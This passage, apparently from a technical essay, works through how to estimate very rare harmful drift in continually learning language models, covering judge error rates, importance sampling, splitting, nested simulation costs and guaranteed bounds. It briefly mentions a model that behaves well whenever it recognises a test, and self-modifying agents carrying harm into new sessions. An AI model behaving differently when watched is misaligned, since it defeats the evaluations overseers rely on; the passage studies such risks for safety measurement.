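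*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula. With the harmful runs as the ones to detect, it is

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate,

where sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that the judge catches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves this equation for the true rate, using a set of human-labelled examples to measure the judge's two error rates. This works well for common failures. For p = 10⁻⁶, however, an error of 10⁻⁷ in the false positive rate already changes the answer by 10%. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 that precisely would take about 100 billion examples that people had confirmed as harmless.

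Rechecking the flagged runs takes much less work. If a second judge has the same error rates but errs independently of the first, about one false flag remains for each true one. Adding a third such judge leaves one false flag per 1,000 true ones. But two language models may well misread the same conversation in the same way. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 500 false flags per million runs would remain, so people would have to read at least some of the cases.

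Importance sampling makes it practical for a person to read every flagged run. With the good proposal for the toy learner, about 300 of the 600 runs are harmful. Skipping this check would be risky because harmless runs have larger weights than harmful ones. A false flag on a run that ended at θ = 1.0 would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the estimate, which is twice the true probability. Splitting copies whichever runs score highly, so the sample can fill up with runs that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. The second check should therefore be part of the definition of harm during the simulation. If reviewers wait until the end, nearly all of the final runs may turn out to be false alarms.

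In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge AI agents on everyday tasks and had people grade a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. On safety criteria, people confirmed 10 of the 17 failures it reported and 81 of the 84 passes. The sample is small and most of these failures would do little damage, but a judge like this needs a great deal of checking before it can support a probability estimate of one in a million.

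A judge that misses 20% of harmful runs at random makes the estimate 20% too low, which hardly matters here. Missing one whole kind of harm, such as that from a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, is much more serious. Rechecking flagged runs can't reveal this, so reviewers also need to read some of the runs that passed. Under plain Monte Carlo, they would be very unlikely to find any missed harm this way. Under the good proposal, a judge that missed 20% of harmful runs would pass about 360 runs, 60 of them harmful, and reading 50 of the 360 would turn up about eight harmful ones. Reviewers would still learn nothing about kinds of harm that the proposal doesn't produce.

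### A rare event inside a rare event

If the definition of harm depends on q(s), the rate of harmful outputs, every run has to end with an estimate of that rate. Statisticians call this nested simulation. The total number of outputs sampled for these estimates is the number of runs times the number sampled per run.

Suppose a run counts as harmful if q(s) exceeds 1%. Measuring a rate near that limit to within 10% takes about 10,000 requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a request and its reply are 500 tokens each, 10,000 requests cost $240, and testing 600 runs costs $144,000. With a limit of one in 10,000, testing each run takes a million requests and costs $24,000, or $14.4 million for all 600. The methods for fixed models can reduce this cost. The method from Reichherzer and colleagues needs far fewer labelled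 outputs, but it extrapolates along a direction that comes from a safety fine-tune, and someone would have to find an equivalent direction for drift.

Inner noise also biases the estimate upward. Many more runs end just below the limit than just above it, so a noisy test misclassifies more runs as over the limit than as under it. To see how large this bias can be, suppose the toy learner's θ can't be observed directly and is instead measured by a test with some number of questions. Each answer equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A run counts as harmful if the average answer is above 1.2.

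| Questions per run | Probability of a measured θ above 1.2 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.6 times too high |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 30% too high |
| 10,000 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3% too high |

With 100 questions, the noise is less than half as large as the natural variation in θ, but the estimate is still nearly ten times too high. More outer runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) describes the general trade-off, in which too few outer runs cause high variance and too few inner runs cause bias.

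The bias in the last two rows falls about tenfold with ten times as many questions, which agrees with a theorem in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026). According to *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018), the number of inner samples the standard method needs is proportional to 1/error, and the number of outer runs is proportional to 1/error². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much computation.

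That paper, whose main example is the risk of a large loss on an investment portfolio, reduces work by testing a case more thoroughly only when it is close to the limit. The reduction would be smaller here because importance sampling and splitting are designed to produce runs near the limit, where the inner test has to be most precise.

A team that only wanted the average of q(s) over all runs could avoid the bias, because even one request per run gives an unbiased estimate of it. But a model that drifts and one that never does can have the same average, as the invented example at the start showed.

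### The price of the simulation

For the toy learner, a relative error of 10% takes about 600 runs with a good proposal, 1,600 starting runs and 26,500 partial reruns with splitting, or 1.2 billion runs with plain Monte Carlo. A real model might need very different numbers, because its drift may not be as easy to simulate.

For an agent that learns through memory, the main cost is doing the tasks it learns from. Koc and colleagues estimate that one everyday task costs $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), simulated users and judges added $0.59 per shopping task, about three times the cost of an everyday task with Sol. At these rates, a run of 100 tasks with Sol, including simulated users and judges, would cost about $78, not counting updates to the memory.

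*Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) reports the token counts for building a complete memory. An agent made 870 attempts at data-analysis tasks, and another process distilled lessons from them in 30 rounds. This used about 25 million tokens in total, which would cost about $270 at Claude Fable 5.2 prices without discounts for repeated input.

| One learning run | Cost per run | Good proposal | Splitting (at most) | Plain Monte Carlo |
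|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol | $78 | $47,000 | $2.2 million | $94 billion |
| Memory: lessons from 870 attempts | $270 | $162,000 | $7.6 million | $324 billion |
| Weights: 8 billion, rented processor | $4.55 | $2,700 | $128,000 | $5.5 billion |
| Weights: 397 billion, Tinker | $330 | $198,000 | $9.3 million | $396 billion |

The figures for weights cover only training. A continually learning model also has to generate its side of the conversations it learns from. At Tinker's prices, generating 50 million tokens would add $375 to a run with the larger model. None of the figures include the final safety test, which could easily cost more than the run.

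The column for the good proposal also leaves out the cost of finding that proposal. For the toy learner, four cross-entropy rounds of 1,000 runs each would take nearly seven times as many runs as the final 600. If training a proposal took as many learning runs as Yang and colleagues needed texts, it would cost $12.7 million at $330 per run, which is more than splitting costs. Importance sampling is therefore cheaper only if someone can guess a good proposal, learn it from a cheaper model or use it for many estimates. With splitting, a team can spread the cost over several definitions of harm by reusing the samples, as Liu and colleagues did.

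Checking an estimate can cost more than producing it. Testing a method on an event with a probability of one in 10,000 takes a million ordinary runs, which would cost $330 million for the larger model. Even at a probability of 1%, the test would cost $3.3 million.

Splitting can also take much longer than importance sampling, whose runs can all happen at once, because the version described earlier replaces one run at a time. If each rerun took an hour, 26,500 of them would take three years. Replacing the lowest tenth of the runs in each round would reduce this to about 155 rounds, which would take less than a week with enough processors to do each round's reruns at once.

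All of these runs are short compared with a real deployment. Composer learned from billions of tokens in every five-hour cycle. Tinker charges $6.60 per million tokens for the 397-billion-weight model, so a run of a hundred cycles with just one billion tokens each would cost $660,000. Even 600 such runs would cost about $400 million.

### Smaller models and approximate updates

The obvious way to reduce compute is to simulate a smaller model. This adds no bias if the small model is used only to choose the proposal distribution or progress score, and the final runs use the real model. If the small model replaces the real one in the final runs, the estimate has a bias of unknown size.

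Evidence is mixed on how well one model can substitute for another. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments, only very large models consistently became misaligned, so a simulation with a small model would have missed most of the risk. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset affected misalignment more than the model did, which suggests that results from one model may carry over to another. But forecasters given information on how weaker models had responded to the same data still did worse than the method based on reading the data.

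Approximate updates can also change the probabilities of rare events much more than those of common ones. Suppose a simulator saves computation by giving the toy learner its experiences in groups of ten. Each update uses the group's average and makes the old θ fade as much as ten ordinary updates would. The probability that the final θ exceeds 0.3 falls only from 9.6% to 8.6%, but the probability of harm falls from 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is 3.5 times too low. Tinker uses a different approximation, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Huynh cites research in which this matched full training on most tasks, but a method that matches typical performance may still get the probability of rare drift wrong.

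A known bound on the approximation error would allow us to correct for that error. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (2023) runs splitting with an approximate score that takes little compute, and uses a bound on the score's error to decide how far to trust it. The method was tested on a physical equation, for which mathematicians can derive such bounds. Nobody has one for the difference between a small language model and a large one.

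### Guaranteed bounds

An estimate may be wrong without warning, so a guaranteed bound is useful even if it is less precise. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the probability that a fixed model gives a harmful reply to one prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token and explore the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When the judge classifies a partial reply as harmful, they add its probability to a running total and stop exploring that branch. The branches don't overlap, so the total can never exceed the true probability, though poor guidance in choosing branches makes the bound lower.

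The guarantee holds only if the judge never flags a harmless reply and a reply that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. In most of the tests, the judge was a list of forbidden words, which satisfies the second condition automatically. That condition is more doubtful for real harm, since a model can quote a dangerous claim and then refute it.

The bounds are very loose. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, 8.6% of ordinary samples were harmful, but the guaranteed lower bound was 4.18 × 10⁻⁹, about 20 million times lower. The method is more useful when ordinary sampling finds no harmful samples. For one such prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, it showed that the probability was at least 5.95 × 10⁻⁷. The tree search provides no upper bound, so an upper bound of 4.9% was taken from a standard confidence interval for ordinary samples. Nazeri and colleagues generated only about 1,000 tokens per bound,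 and generating more would narrow the gap.

A team can use a lower bound to prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but it needs an upper bound to prove that the model is safe enough. Importance sampling can supply an upper bound if the weights of harmful runs have a known ceiling. In the toy learner, no harmful run has a weight above 1.15 × 10⁻⁶. If 600 runs gave an estimate of 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee with 95% confidence that p is below 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops similar guarantees for control systems. For a language model, nobody can state the ceiling, because a harmful run to which the proposal gives too little probability could have an enormous weight.

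The tree search wouldn't work for drift either, because it adds up the probabilities of individual histories. If a run contained 500,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, its probability would be about 10⁻²²⁸⁷⁹, and adding up any feasible number of such runs wouldn't give a useful bound. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) instead seeks formal guarantees for the updates themselves. If developers could prove that a range of weights was safe and block every update that left it, they wouldn't need to estimate the probability of the kind of harm the proof ruled out.

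### The missing study

No published study seems to have applied rare-event simulation to a language model that keeps learning. The closest work, *Embedding generalization within the learning dynamics* (2024), studies a general mathematical model of a learner rather than a language model in use. It treats training as a path through the space of weights, subject to small random disturbances, and uses rare-event simulation to look for the most likely path to a chosen region of that space.

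The analysis of rare events in fixed language models is also recent, and Dorman and colleagues describe it as "still in its infancy". Research on drift mostly measures common failures. For example, the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 of 21 self-modifying agent set-ups carried harm over into new sessions.

A first study could be inexpensive if it used a small model. If each run took one minute, a million ordinary runs would cost about $47,000 at the H100 price above. That would be enough runs to measure a drift probability of one in 10,000 to within 10%, and the estimates from importance sampling and splitting could then be checked against that measurement.
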